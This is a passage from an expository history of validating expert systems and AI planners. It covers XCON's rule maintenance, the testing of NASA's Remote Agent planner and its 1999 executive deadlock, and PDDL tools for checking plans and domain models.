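The table shows how the rule base grew. The figures up to 1980 are McDermott's. The 1983 figure comes from Kube-Dojo's *The Rule-Based Fortune*, an online history that summarises a 1984 retrospective by McDermott and Judith Bachant of DEC. The last figure comes from *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987).

| Date | Rules | Stage |
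|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | prototype |
| September 1979 | 750 | version that went to the expert panel |
| June 1980 | 500 | after the rewrite |
| December 1980 | 850 | in use at all US assembly plants |
| November 1983 | 3,300 | covers all DEC systems sold in significant volume |
| 1987 | 6,200 | DEC is writing a successor |

Most of this growth came from extending what R1 could do rather than from fixing mistakes. Of the 350 rules R1 gained in the second half of 1980, only about 100 supplied knowledge that the problem reports had shown to be missing. The others let it handle incomplete orders the way the factory wanted, follow special instructions for large customers, and lay out cabinets in a real room.

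Soloway and colleagues estimated that about half the rules changed every year, or about sixty a week for 6,200 rules. The expert panel of 1979 had needed about 58 hours to check 50 orders, so DEC could not have repeated that check for each week's changes and relied on people to watch the output instead. According to Kube-Dojo, former technical editors, who used to configure the orders themselves, became reviewers of R1's work. Wrong or missing rules eventually became rare, but missing component descriptions were still a problem after tens of thousands of orders.

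DEC planned a group of 12 people for the first year of maintenance: a manager, three people to collect component data, five to maintain the rules and three to organise how the plants used the program. Polit, who worked at DEC, recalls in *R1 And Beyond* (1984) that most of them were engineers with no expertise in AI, and that they needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could take over. To avoid a repeat, the company set up a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of any expert system.

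The money seems to have been well spent. *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a Middlesex University lecture page, says that by 1986 the program had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy and was estimated to be saving DEC $25 million a year. Even if the true saving was several times smaller, it would have paid for a much larger group than the original twelve. The program still got two to five configurations in every hundred wrong. In 1981, McDermott had worried that R1's supporters did not realise it would always make mistakes, and doubted whether a large corporation would be emotionally ready to give real responsibility to a program it knew to be fallible.

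### Why readable rules were hard to change

Two of R1's rules for power supplies show how the meaning of one rule can depend on another. In simplified form:

- **Rule 2:** if a module of any type is in the cabinet, there is space for its power supply and a supply is available, put the supply in the space.
- **Rule 7:** if the module is a unibus adaptor (which connects the processor to slower devices), there is space, a supply is available and an H7101 regulator is available, put in both the supply and the regulator.

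On its own, rule 2 would wrongly give a unibus adaptor a power supply without the regulator it needs. R1 still got this case right because of how its interpreter chose between rules. When two rules matched and one used all the working-memory items the other used plus at least one more, the interpreter treated that rule as the special case and fired it. Rule 7 uses everything rule 2 does, plus the regulator, so the interpreter fired rule 7.

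A maintainer might then edit rule 2 so that it also requires a free cooling fan. The edit leaves rule 7 unchanged, but rule 2 now uses an item that rule 7 does not. Neither rule is a special case of the other, so the interpreter has to choose between them some other way. If it picks rule 2, the supply goes in without a regulator and is no longer available, so rule 7 can no longer fire. A reviewer who read only the edited rule would miss the problem.

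This danger lies within a single context, where a careful maintainer might look for it, but working memory also carries effects from one context to another. For instance, a terminal multiplexer (a board that connects several terminals) needs panel space in the same cabinet as the box that holds it. R1 assigns boxes to cabinets first and places boards later. A change to the rules for boxes can therefore leave no panel space for a multiplexer many steps later, and R1 may respond by rearranging other boards or adding another box to the order. A table like ONCOCIN's could not capture these effects, because R1's rules kept changing the memory that other rules read.

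McDermott tried to measure how tightly the rules were connected by counting, for each rule, how many others could fire immediately after it. Calculating the exact average was "more or less impossible", because it required tracing the effects of every possible order. The contexts limited the average to eight at most. In 20 sample orders the average was about two, but almost a third of the rules fired in none of them, so the true figure was probably higher. Each order took about 1,000 steps, and even two or three possible successors at each step allow an enormous number of paths.

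McDermott did not regard this as a serious problem in 1980. The report calls refining the rules "quite easy" and says that bad side effects were rare and mostly stayed within the context of the changed rule. That was reasonable for 772 rules, most of which McDermott had written within the past year. A year later McDermott was less confident, and wrote that adding knowledge bit by bit tends to make a rule base convoluted and harder for maintainers to understand. The rewrite had removed about 150 rules just by merging duplicates, generalising and simplifying, and McDermott expected R1 to need at least one more rewrite.

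In 1987, Soloway and colleagues reported that XCON still performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder to change. Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991), in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, call its upkeep a "nightmare". They identify two general causes: a rule's purpose is usually implicit, and the order in which rules fire depends on a complicated procedure inside the interpreter.

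Yen and colleagues give the example of a toy program in OPS5, the language of the rewritten R1, in which a monkey tries to grab bananas from a ceiling. An existing rule covers any object on the ceiling and has the monkey move a ladder underneath it. A programmer adds a rule for objects *fixed* to the ceiling, such as a fan, which marks the goal as failed. The new rule is more specific in meaning, but they say that OPS5 measures specificity by counting a rule's conditions, and "fixed" only adds detail to a condition both rules already have. The counts are equal, so it is very hard to predict which rule will fire.

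Maintainers of other expert systems had the same trouble. Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal (1987), in *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support*, describe a rule base that turned astronomers' proposals into detailed scheduling parameters. They found it very hard to work out what else a new rule might affect.

### RIME and a different kind of rule

In response, DEC began to rewrite XCON in RIME, a new rule-based language. RIME made the control structure explicit, so maintainers no longer had to infer the order of steps from how the interpreter broke ties, and it grouped rules by their role. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993) explain in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* that the knowledge had become too complex for one person to maintain. Dividing the rules into modules let each maintainer specialise in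 part of the product range.

These changes address the power-supply problem because they let a maintainer see which rules compete and which one should win. They could not slow the arrival of new products, which forced so many edits. The evidence that RIME made upkeep easier is thin. Soloway and colleagues assessed its potential while DEC was still writing the new version, so their evaluation was a forecast. Confirming it would require a record of later edits and the faults they caused. Six years later, Wright and colleagues wrote that DEC developed RIME's techniques to make maintenance easier and cheaper, but they didn't say how much it saved.

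Wright and colleagues built PROSE, a configurator for telephone equipment at AT&T, by stating which configurations are legal instead of writing rules that assemble one step by step. For example, one type of shelf has seven slots that two kinds of circuit pack must share, so the number of packs of the first kind can be at most seven minus the number of the second. A reader can check a finished shelf against that statement without knowing the order in which the packs were added. PROSE used the same knowledge to generate configurations and to check those that customers had drawn up, which gave AT&T the kind of test oracle that R1 lacked. Product experts could also follow the statements with a little help, and often corrected misunderstandings when they reviewed the statements with the developers.

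AT&T still had to keep the statements up to date. Some of its products changed almost as fast as DEC's, on schedules the developers did not control, and a configurator could not produce valid orders for the new equipment until its statements were updated.

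## The Remote Agent: testing a planner's model before it flew a spacecraft

In May 1999, the Remote Agent became the first AI agent to control a NASA spacecraft, a probe called Deep Space 1 that NASA had launched to test new technology. The program planned on board, using a hand-written model of the probe. Its developers had to test the model in advance because nobody could review the plans before the program carried them out, whereas DEC's reviewers could catch a bad XCON configuration before a factory built it. The planner showed no faults in flight, but a timing error in the software that executed the plans stopped the experiment on its second day.

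### Goals, timelines and constraints

Ground controllers usually send a spacecraft a detailed list of timed commands. They gave the Remote Agent goals instead, such as an hour of navigation work every day and at most 12 hours of thrust from the ion engine. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes the system's three programs. The planner chose activities that would meet the goals and scheduled them. The executive broke each activity into commands, sent them and checked whether they took effect. Livingstone, the fault-diagnosis program, compared the commands with sensor readings to infer which components had failed, and suggested repairs. If no repair worked, the executive put the spacecraft into a safe idle state and requested a new plan from the planner.

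Several spacecraft systems are active at once and a single turn can take more than an hour, so the planner needed a richer domain model (the symbolic world model that a planner searches) than STRIPS allowed. In *The New Millennium Remote Agent*, Muscettola, Nayak and colleagues (1998) describe a model with a timeline for each feature of the spacecraft that can change, such as the direction it points or the state of its camera. Each timeline has exactly one value at any moment, and a period with one value is called a token. Tokens represent both activities, such as turning, and steady states, such as pointing at Earth. The designers dropped the usual distinction between activities and states because it was hard to draw. For example, the spacecraft may fire its thrusters more often to hold a precise direction than to turn.

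Constraints state which tokens must accompany each other. In simplified form, the entry for the ion engine is:

```
thrusting(heading, level)
  immediately before:  engine on standby
  immediately after:   engine on standby
  throughout:          probe points steadily along heading
  power:               2,416 watts
```

The planner starts from the goals and the probe's current state, and adds tokens until the plan meets every constraint. For example, a goal to thrust adds a period of steady pointing, which may require a turn beforehand. When the planner reaches a dead end, it backs up and tries another choice. Each plan took 50 to 90 minutes to generate on the probe's processor.

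### A standard that did not come from the model

*Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* (Smith, Feather and Muscettola, 2000) distinguishes two ways a planner can fail. It may run out of time before it finds a plan, which the paper calls a convergence failure, or it may produce an incorrect plan. A simple program can detect the first kind by checking whether a plan appeared within the time limit. Detecting the second kind requires someone to define what a correct plan is.

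The team tested the planner on selected cases and wrote a test oracle to judge the results. Ideally, they would have proved that every plan the model allows meets the requirements for operating the probe, as one can for the file agent with its two schemas. They thought such a proof might be possible for some requirements, but that the general problem was almost certainly undecidable, meaning that no procedure could settle every case.

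In addition to the domain model, the team wrote a much smaller set of requirements in first-order logic, and spacecraft engineers reviewed them in English. The oracle loaded each plan into a database and tested whether it met the logical versions. Checking plans only against the domain model would have missed errors caused by constraints the model lacked. For example, if the model's author had forgotten that the probe must point steadily while the engine thrusts, the planner might schedule a turn in the middle of a burn, and the check would pass the plan.

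The Remote Agent team only partly followed Preece's advice to use different experts for the second source of knowledge, since the planning team drafted both the model and the requirements, and the engineers only reviewed the requirements. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the list of requirements might be incomplete, and that the English the engineers approved might not match the logic the oracle ran.

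The team also compared plans with the domain model to test whether the planning engine obeyed it. Feather and Smith's *Automatic Generation of Test Oracles* describes a translator that turned the model's more than 200 constraints into database queries. Each query checked whether every token of one kind had a matching token in the required position. The checker took about two minutes per plan, and the team used it on thousands of plans.

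A plan can pass such a query trivially. For example, if the engine never fires, the plan satisfies every constraint on thrusting. The checker therefore reported trivial passes separately, and for the others it listed the tokens that satisfied the constraint. The planning experts had asked for this detail because they wanted to know that a plan had passed for the right reasons.

### Choosing the test cases

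Smith and colleagues described the planner's inputs with 20 parameters, including the start time, the state of the camera, the number of asteroids to photograph and the length of turns. Many had a huge or infinite range of values, so a tester picked a few for each, usually at the extremes or where the planner's behaviour seemed likely to change. Even these few values allowed billions of combinations.

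The team used two methods to reduce the number of test cases. The first, all-pairs testing, chooses cases so that every pair of values from different parameters occurs together at least once. A single case with 20 parameters covers 190 pairs, so a modest number of cases is enough. For *k* parameters with *v* values each, the number needed is proportional to (*v*/2) log₂ *k*, so doubling *k* adds only a fixed number of cases.

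However, failures in all-pairs cases are hard to diagnose because each case differs from the normal situation in many ways at once. The second method, all-values testing, starts from a baseline known to work and changes one parameter at a time, so if a case fails, the changed value must be responsible. This takes one case for the baseline and one for every other value of each parameter. After the team fixed the bugs these cases revealed, many of the all-pairs failures went away too.

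The two methods produced 126 and 119 cases, and the team added 22 to test the planner's connections to other software. These add up to 267, but Smith and colleagues give the total as 289. They sorted the bugs into convergence failures, incorrect plans, interface faults and faults in the planning engine, the general-purpose program that searches the model. The last column of the table below gives the share of known bugs that all-values and all-pairs testing caught between them.

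| Kind of bug | Found by all-values tests | Found only by all-pairs tests | Found in other ways | Share caught by the two methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence | 20 | 12 | 1 | 97% |
| Correctness | 37 | 5 | 9 | 82% |
| Interface | 25 | 3 | 24 | 54% |
| Engine | 22 | 5 | 30 | 47% |
| Total | 104 | 25 | 64 | 67% |

Together, the two methods caught 88% of the convergence and correctness bugs but only about half of the interface and engine bugs. These are shares of the known bugs, so we can't infer from them how many remained. All-pairs testing helped most with convergence bugs, probably because a planner often gets stuck when several constraints interact.

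One bug the tests missed depended on three quantities: the time the ion engine needed to start, the time until the next session of navigation photographs, and the length of the turn from the thrusting direction to the first asteroid. All-pairs testing can't reliably catch such a bug, because each pair of values may be harmless without the third. The team found it by luck while assembling the software. An equation relating the three quantities would have identified the values to test, but the test generator didn't use the domain model's structure.

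### No measure of coverage

Testers of ordinary programs can count how many lines of code their tests have run. Testers of expert systems can trace conclusions back through the rules to the inputs that produce them, as KB-Reducer did. Smith and colleagues knew of no equivalent for planners. A planner's search makes the connection between inputs and plans so complicated that they couldn't see how to work backwards from plans to inputs and keep the number of cases reasonable.

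Without a measure of coverage, the Remote Agent's testers had to rely on intuition, and they probably ran more cases than they needed to reduce the risk of gaps. Even after the planner had worked in flight, they had no objective estimate of its reliability. They suggested that future testers count how many of the model's constraints the tests exercise, and in how many different ways. They also proposed testing goals that compete for a scarce resource such as power, since those are the most likely to interfere with each other.

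### Where the testers' time went

The developers released a new version of the software every six to eight weeks, and the testers ran the full set of cases each time. Smith and colleagues report the effort for one round:

| Task | Work-weeks |
|---|---|
| Updating and debugging test cases and tools | 3.0 |
| Running the cases and the automatic checks | 0.1 |
| Reviewing the results | 1.5 |
| Filing bug reports | 0.5 |
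| Confirming that bugs had been fixed | 0.5 |
| Total | 5.6 |

Running the tests took about half a day of work. More than half the effort went into keeping the tests up to date, because every release changed at least one of the planner's inputs, sometimes without notice. The test files expressed goals and starting conditions as tokens, so adding a parameter to a token in the model could break the files. Making the corrections usually took only a day or two. Most of the time went into finding undocumented changes and debugging the updated tests. An outdated input could make a test fail when the planner was sound or pass when it was faulty.

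Many new parameters only carried values from one constraint to another, so the team made these private to the model and had the software fill them in automatically. This cut the number of parameter changes that affected the tests from 30 to 10.

Automation helped less with finding out why a case had failed. If the plan was incorrect, the tester could examine it, and the oracle identified the tokens at fault. If the planner produced no plan, the tester had to read through a record of its search or compare that record with one from a similar case that had worked.

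### Late changes to the mission

Most of the tests were variations on two schedules, one of 12 hours and one of six days. In March 1999, two months before the experiment, the managers of Deep Space 1 asked for changes. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues explain in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that the managers did not want the program to switch the camera off, because they were concerned about temperature. They also wanted only about 12 hours of thrust, so that the probe would stay on course for an asteroid in July. The team compressed the six-day schedule into two days.

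The shorter schedule had less slack between activities, so the planner had to back up and try again more often. The testers had also assumed that no turn would take longer than 20 minutes, but some could take over an hour. Smith and colleagues write in one place that the new schedule exposed no new bugs and in another that it caused new convergence failures. The account by Nayak and colleagues supports the second statement. They report 22 requests for changes to the planner in 1999, after formal testing had ended, nearly all because it could not find a plan in time.

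The team had no time to redo the whole test suite for the new schedule, so they concentrated on when a fault might force the planner to start again. Replanning could begin at any of the 172,800 seconds in the two days. From their knowledge of the domain model, the engineers identified 25 moments at which the structure of the plan would change. They ran 88 tests at, near or between those moments and found two more bugs. They also calculated that the planner would fail to find a plan at about 0.5% of possible start times, or roughly 14 minutes in the two days, and prepared a procedure in case that happened. Choosing tests this way was much closer to the model-based test selection that Smith and colleagues wanted, but the engineers had to do it by hand.

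Fixing bugs was also becoming risky, since any change could introduce a new bug and there was little time to retest. From January 1999, a board of senior team members had to approve each change. It rejected 18 of the 66 requests, including six of the last ten. In those cases the team often preferred to fly with a known bug and avoid the situations that would trigger it.

### The deadlock

The Remote Agent took over at 11:04 a.m. California time on Monday 17 May. The planner's search unexpectedly followed a different path from the one in ground rehearsals, because the list of target asteroids on the probe differed from the copy used in the rehearsals. It still produced a correct plan. When the team simulated a camera switch that was stuck on, the planner made a new plan that left the camera running. The probe photographed asteroids and then started its engine.

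At about seven on Tuesday morning, controllers realised the Remote Agent had not sent the command to stop thrusting. Under the constraint shown earlier, any valid plan returns the engine to standby after a burn. The plan satisfied it, but the executive had stopped carrying out the plan.

Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, describe the fault. Two tasks in the executive ran at the same time and signalled each other when they had something to report. A counter went up with every signal. The first task repeated these steps:

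1. Compare the counter with the value recorded last time.
2. If it has not changed, sleep until a signal arrives.
3. Record the new value and send a signal to the second task.

The comparison in step 1 was meant to keep the task from going to sleep if a signal had arrived while it was busy. But if a signal arrived after the comparison and just before the task went to sleep, the task still went to sleep and missed the signal. The second task was waiting for a signal that the first would send only after waking, so neither could continue. This deadlock resulted from a race condition, an error that depends on which of two events happens first. The remedy is to make the comparison and going to sleep a single step that nothing can interrupt.

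The error had not appeared in over 300 hours of ground tests of the complete system, although the program had run the same code thousands of times. Repetition is weak evidence against an error of this kind, because the testers did not control the order in which the tasks ran. That order can change with the operating system or with whatever else the computer is doing.

By Tuesday afternoon the team had found the cause and written a correction. The managers of Deep Space 1 decided not to send it to the probe because it had not been tested enough and the deadlock was unlikely to recur. They accepted a new six-hour schedule, which ran on Friday and completed the experiment's remaining objectives. During that run, a message about the engine's state was lost before it reached the Remote Agent, so the program's record of that state became wrong. The error did no harm, but a correct model would not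 have prevented it, because the program also needs accurate information about the current state.

### An error of the same form, two years earlier

Havelund and colleagues had found an almost identical error in another part of the executive in 1997. They used SPIN, a model checker. A model checker explores every state that a simplified model of a program can reach, including every order in which the program's tasks can run. They reduced about 3,000 lines of the executive's code to a 500-line model, then checked whether every task releases everything it has reserved before it ends, and whether every task ends or is stopped if a condition it depends on stops holding. Researchers later applied model checkers to planning models as well.

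SPIN explored up to 200,000 states in at most 20 seconds, and the analysis revealed five errors. Four arose from tasks interrupting each other at unexpected moments. In one, a routine that watched for inconsistencies checked for new events, found none and went to sleep, missing any event that arrived after the check but before it slept. The executive's programmers thought testing would probably not have found these errors.

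The 1997 analysis did not prevent the deadlock because the faulty code was written after the study ended. Havelund's group also had no mandate to check the rest of the executive, since its purpose was to evaluate the method.

After the flight, the same group tested whether model checking could have caught the deadlock. They worked over a weekend without contact with the team that had already diagnosed it. Half the group read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines, and the other half modelled those lines and found the deadlock by Sunday. The test was not quite blind, because they knew that the failure involved two processes signalling each other, and some of them recognised the pattern from 1997. The exercise is good evidence that a model checker can quickly confirm a suspicion about a small piece of code, but weaker evidence that it would have found the error in the whole executive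 without a hint.

The main obstacle to checking everything this way was the labor required. In 1997, the group spent about 12 person-weeks building the model and about one week checking it. That was more than twice the effort of a full round of planner tests, and it covered only part of one program. Most of the work was translating the code by hand and deciding which details to leave out. The group never proved that their simplifications preserved every error, so the code could have contained faults that the model lacked. SPIN's exhaustive search, like the planner, therefore depended on whether a hand-written model matched what it described.

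### Checking the software that carries out the plan

Bernard and colleagues write, "Model validation alone does not suffice." Because time was limited, they had aimed their formal tests at the models and expected those tests to expose faults in the engines and interfaces as well. They considered this reasonable for code that had been in use for years, but newer code had no such record. There was some warning of this in the table of bugs, where tests designed to vary the planner's goals and starting conditions had caught only about half of the known faults in its engine and interfaces.

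An overseer who approves a plan against an accurate model knows what will happen if the software follows the plan. On Deep Space 1, the safeguards against software that did not follow the plan were outside the Remote Agent. The program reported each activity as it began, so controllers could see that the plan had stalled. Controllers or the probe's ordinary fault-protection software could also shut the program down with a single command. Neither safeguard depended on the domain model being right or on the executive working properly.

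Bernard and colleagues concluded that developers should use formal methods on the engines, despite the expense. A new mission needs a new domain model but can reuse the engines, so several missions could share the cost of checking them.

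## PDDL: checking plans and checking the models behind them

The Remote Agent's developers wrote a plan checker for their own planner's modelling language. Most planning researchers now share a notation, PDDL, so one program can check plans from many planners. Such a program shows whether a plan is correct according to the domain model, but not whether the model is right. Other tools check the model by looking for contradictions in it or searching for plans it allows that nobody would want. These tools can find errors that plan checking misses, but they can only compare parts of the model with each other or with something else that people have written down.

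### A common language and a race between planners

PDDL derives from the STRIPS notation of 1971. As Chrpa and Vallati recount in *Knowledge Engineering in Planning*, researchers introduced it for the International Planning Competition of 1998. A PDDL task comes in two files. The domain file holds the predicates and action schemas, and stays the same from one problem to the next. The problem file lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. The schema for delete(f) would look like this, with "on-drive" in place of "exists", which PDDL reserves for another purpose:

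```
(:action delete
  :parameters (?f)
  :precondition (and (on-drive ?f) (backed-up ?f))
  :effect (not (on-drive ?f)))
```

Fox and Long argue in *PDDL+* that a common language lets researchers reuse each other's work and compare their systems directly. They also call it a compromise between what applications need to express and what basic research can handle. Later versions of PDDL added numbers, actions that take time, constraints on the whole course of a plan, and continuous processes. But Chrpa and Vallati report that no planner supports every feature of even the 1998 version, and they advise modellers to use as few features as possible. So someone modelling a backup service that discards copies after thirty days has a practical reason to leave out the expiry.

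The competitions scored planners on speed and plan quality. For the comparison to be fair, every planner had to work from the same domain model, so an entrant could win with a better search method but not with a better model. Chrpa and Vallati say that the competitions drove much of the research on planners, while methods for developing models received relatively little attention. A separate modelling competition began in 2005 and attracted far fewer entrants. In 2016 it gave teams written scenarios to model on the spot. *Engineering Knowledge for Automated Planning* (McCluskey, Vaquero and Vallati, 2017) reports that most teams used only a text editor and that some did not know specialised tools existed.

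### Simulating a plan with VAL

The planning competitions have used a plan checker called VAL since 2002. For a simple PDDL model, such a checker applies the STRIPS update rule to each action in turn, rejects the plan if a precondition fails, and tests whether the goal holds at the end.

Suppose the shared drive again holds a report with a backup and some notes without one, and the goal is to get rid of the notes:

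| Step | Preconditions | Satisfied? | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | exists(report), backed-up(report), exists(notes) |
| back-up(notes) | exists(notes) | yes | the same, plus backed-up(notes) |
| delete(notes) | exists(notes), backed-up(notes) | yes | exists(report), backed-up(report), backed-up(notes) |

The notes are gone, so the plan is valid. The one-step plan delete(notes) fails immediately, because backed-up(notes) is not in the initial state.

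The checker goes through the plan once and doesn't search, so it can be much simpler than a planner. Cesta and colleagues point out that verifying a planner's output is much easier than showing that the planner is correct. An overseer with a sound checker therefore doesn't need to trust the plan's source, which could be a planner, a person or a neural network.

Now suppose the model's author forgot to list backed-up(f) as a precondition of delete(f). The checker will accept the one-step plan, and the notes will be lost. A planner that looks for short plans will also choose this plan over the longer, safe one. The planner and the checker have both worked correctly, and a second checker using the same model would give the same answer.

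### Invariants and legal states

One way to find such an omission is to identify invariants, which are statements that should be true in every state the model can reach. PDDL gives little help with this. McCluskey and colleagues write that it typically leaves implicit which states are acceptable, so people have to record that knowledge in another notation.

Some programs discover invariants from the action schemas. Wickler's *Using Planning Domain Features to Facilitate Knowledge Engineering* describes one called TIM, which works out how actions move objects from one condition to another. In a delivery model, for example, loading a package onto a truck might remove the fact that it is at the depot and add the fact that it is in the truck, while unloading does the reverse. A package is then always in exactly one place. If the modeler forgot to make loading remove the old location, a package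 could be at the depot and in the truck at once, and the invariant would no longer hold. The modeler would still have to notice that the invariant was missing from TIM's output.

Wickler's method infers which objects belong to the same type from the positions they occupy in preconditions and effects. It also looks for effects that contradict each other and for actions that reverse other actions. The domain's author can compare the results with what the domain file declares. Wickler tested the method on several domains, mostly from the planning competitions, and found that it could expose mistakes in hand-written models.

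McCluskey and Porteous proposed in the 1990s that authors should start with the objects. In this object-centred method, the author first lists the states that each kind of object may be in, and only then writes the actions that move objects between them. A file on the shared drive could have three legal states:

1. on the drive without a backup
2. on the drive with a backup
3. deleted, with a backup

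The action back-up(f) takes a file from state 1 to state 2, and delete(f) takes it from state 2 to state 3. If delete(f) lacks the precondition backed-up(f), it can also take a file from state 1 to a state that isn't on the list, in which neither the original file nor a copy exists.

*Issues in Planning Domain Model Engineering* (McCluskey, Vaquero and Vallati, 2016) reports that GIPO, a graphical modelling tool built around this method, included a check that every action preserves the stated invariants. Such a check would catch the missing precondition before anyone ran a planner, because the modeller has described the same knowledge as both states and actions, and the two descriptions disagree. It would not catch the thirty-day expiry, because the modeller left that out of both descriptions.

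### Searching for plans nobody wants

Model checkers can follow longer sequences of actions. The designers state a property that every plan should have, and the model checker searches the domain model for a plan that violates it. If it finds one, they correct the model and search again. Cesta and colleagues explain that, unlike testing, an exhaustive search that finds no such plan shows that the model allows none. However, the number of states usually grows exponentially with the size of the model, so the method works only for models of moderate size. It also starts from one fixed initial state, as McCluskey and colleagues point out, whereas a planner has to work from many.

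Cesta and colleagues translated the model behind MrSPOCK, their planner for Mars Express, into the languages of two model checkers. They could then check, for example, that whenever the orbiter makes scientific observations, it later communicates with Earth. But the model did not contain all the rules that MrSPOCK followed. One rule required maintenance sessions to be between two and five orbits apart. Only the program that built the plans enforced it, so an auditor who read only the model would not have known about it. The team therefore checked finished plans as well as the model.

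A model checker can also raise false alarms. *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties* (Shrinah and Eder, 2018) discusses an earlier study of a planner that had to schedule five activities that each produced a block of data. The buffer held four blocks, and two other activities could free space in it. The designers wanted to confirm that every plan included all five data-producing activities. The model checker found a sequence that used both space-freeing activities while the buffer was still empty, then filled the buffer with four blocks and had no room for a fifth. But the planner would never have returned this sequence as a plan, because its goal was to schedule all five. Designers who try to eliminate such a sequence may restrict the model unnecessarily, which can block useful plans or introduce a real error.

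Shrinah and Eder's remedy is to count a violation only if it occurs on the way to the goal. For a safety property *p* and a goal *g*, they ask the model checker to verify

¬(F ¬*p* ∧ F *g*)

where F means "at some point". The only sequences that contradict this formula are those that both violate *p* and achieve *g*. They also block all further actions once *g* is true, because a planner stops there.

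The demonstration of the method uses a model of cave diving in which each swim or photograph empties a tank of oxygen. The goal is to photograph a place in the cave and return to the surface. The safety property is that the diver is never inside the cave, away from the entrance, without a full tank within reach.

| What the check included | Violation found |
|---|---|
| Safety property alone | The diver swims in with one tank and is stranded |
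| Safety property and a goal of taking the photograph | The diver swims in with two tanks, takes the photograph and is stranded |
| Safety property and the full goal | The diver completes the dive, goes back in with one tank and is stranded |
| Safety property and the full goal, with no actions after it | None |

Shrinah and Eder regard the first three results as false alarms, but an overseer should take the second more seriously because the model allows a plan that strands the diver underwater. Only the goal's requirement to return to the surface rules that plan out. If a user asked only for a photograph, the planner could return a plan that drowns the diver.

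The result also covers only one goal and one initial state. Shrinah and Eder accept this limit because planners work on one problem at a time. They also expect that designers could check every goal in applications with few of them, but an agent that takes open-ended requests would have too many. Suppose that delete(f) lacks its backup precondition and the goal is to back up the report. No plan for that goal needs a deletion, so the model passes. The error becomes dangerous if someone then asks the agent to free some space.

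The method may still produce some false alarms. Shrinah and Eder's definition excludes plans with unnecessary actions, but their formula would also flag a plan that makes a needless detour through an unsafe state, recovers and then reaches the goal. However, if the search finds nothing, every plan that stops on reaching the goal is safe in the model, including plans with detours.

### What makes a domain model good

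In a 2017 paper, McCluskey and colleagues defined several standards more general than a list of forbidden plans. A model is *accurate* if everything in it is true of the application as described in the requirements. It is *complete* if, for a given problem, it allows all acceptable plans and no others. A language is *adequate* if it is expressive enough to write a complete model in. Basic PDDL cannot represent time, for instance, so it is inadequate if the requirements include a thirty-day expiry for backups.

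A model can be complete without being accurate. For example, it might contain a false action that no plan for the required problems uses. Testers who look only at those plans would not notice the action, but it could cause harm once people give the planner new problems.

When the requirements are in ordinary language, checking a model's accuracy means judging whether each of its statements is true. McCluskey and colleagues report that, in practice, developers often validate a model only by seeing whether it leads to an acceptable plan. Vallati and McCluskey write in *A Quality Framework for Automated Planning Knowledge Models* that people usually rewrite a validated model to make the planner faster. Automatic rewriting tends to make the model harder to interpret. An auditor would need to know that the version the planner uses is equivalent to the one people checked.

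Even experts who write a model by hand may not describe the world as it is. In one scenario from the 2016 modelling competition, a hero exploring a dungeon dies on entering a monster's room without a sword, or on trying to leave a room with an active trap. The competitors wrote one action for moving with a sword, which excludes rooms with traps, and another for moving without one, which excludes rooms with monsters. Dying is therefore impossible in these models. Leaving out fatal moves helps planners perform well, but a reader of the models would not learn that monsters kill. Chrpa and Vallati conclude that modellers should separate the description of the world from advice about what to do in it.

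The schema delete(f) has the same flaw. A real drive will delete a file whether or not a backup exists, so the precondition backed-up(f) is a rule about what the agent *should* do, encoded as a fact about what can happen. A more accurate model would let delete(f) apply to any existing file and state separately that every plan must leave the original or a copy of each file in place. An overseer could then see both the danger and the rule against it, and change the rule without altering the description of the drive.

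### Three ways to write the same model

If these checks are useful, people should build better models with tools that include them than with a text editor. In *Knowledge Engineering Tools in Planning* (2013), Shah, Chrpa and colleagues compared three methods: a PDDL expert with a text editor, the diagram-based tool itSIMPLE, and GIPO. They applied them to road-accident management, urban traffic control and machine-tool calibration. Shah had drawn up the requirements for the road-accident model from accident-management manuals and discussions with the people involved.

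With the text editor, the expert could write a first version of the model quickly, but that version then needed a lot of testing. The expert would run a planner on small problems, look for mistakes in the plans and add conditions to prevent them. This tended to leave the model with more constraints than it needed, and errors could survive if no test exposed them. Using the text editor was also the method most prone to bugs, and the quality of the model depended entirely on the expert.

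With itSIMPLE, the modeller draws diagrams of the objects and their possible changes, and the tool generates the PDDL. The resulting models were about 10% longer than the hand-written ones but clearer, and the diagrams served as documentation. However, itSIMPLE could not read the generated PDDL back in after someone edited it in another program, so even a small correction had to go through several steps in the tool to keep the diagrams consistent with the model.

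GIPO took the most time and produced models about twice as long, because the author had to state the legal conditions of each object explicitly. But its checks found bugs before anyone ran a planner, and the first version was very close to the final one. GIPO's language could not represent actions that take time, which matters when the purpose is to reach an accident quickly.

These are a research team's impressions of its own work, without counts of the errors each method left. Two members had also helped develop GIPO. The comparison makes it plausible that stating legal conditions separately exposes mistakes, but it can't show how many, or whether the extra time was worth it.

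### Repairing a model from examples

People often know whether a plan should work before they know what is wrong with the model. *Towards Automated Modeling Assistance* (Lin, Grastien and Bercher, 2023) presents a program that takes a plan known to be valid and finds the smallest set of edits to the model's preconditions and effects that would make the plan work. The program repaired all but one of the flawed models in the test set within a second.

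That program can only correct a model that is too strict. The version of delete(f) without its backup precondition is too permissive. *Told You That Will Not Work* (Lin, Grastien and colleagues, 2025) handles such cases by adding negative plans, which the model accepts but shouldn't. The user also has to say which action in the plan should fail.

Suppose an expert says that delete(notes) should fail when the notes have no backup. Adding either of two preconditions would ensure this. The first is that the file has a backup. The second is that the file does *not* exist, which contradicts the existing precondition and prevents the agent from deleting anything. Both edits are equally small, so the negative plan alone can't determine which is right. If the expert adds that backing up the notes and then deleting them should work, only the first edit fits both statements.

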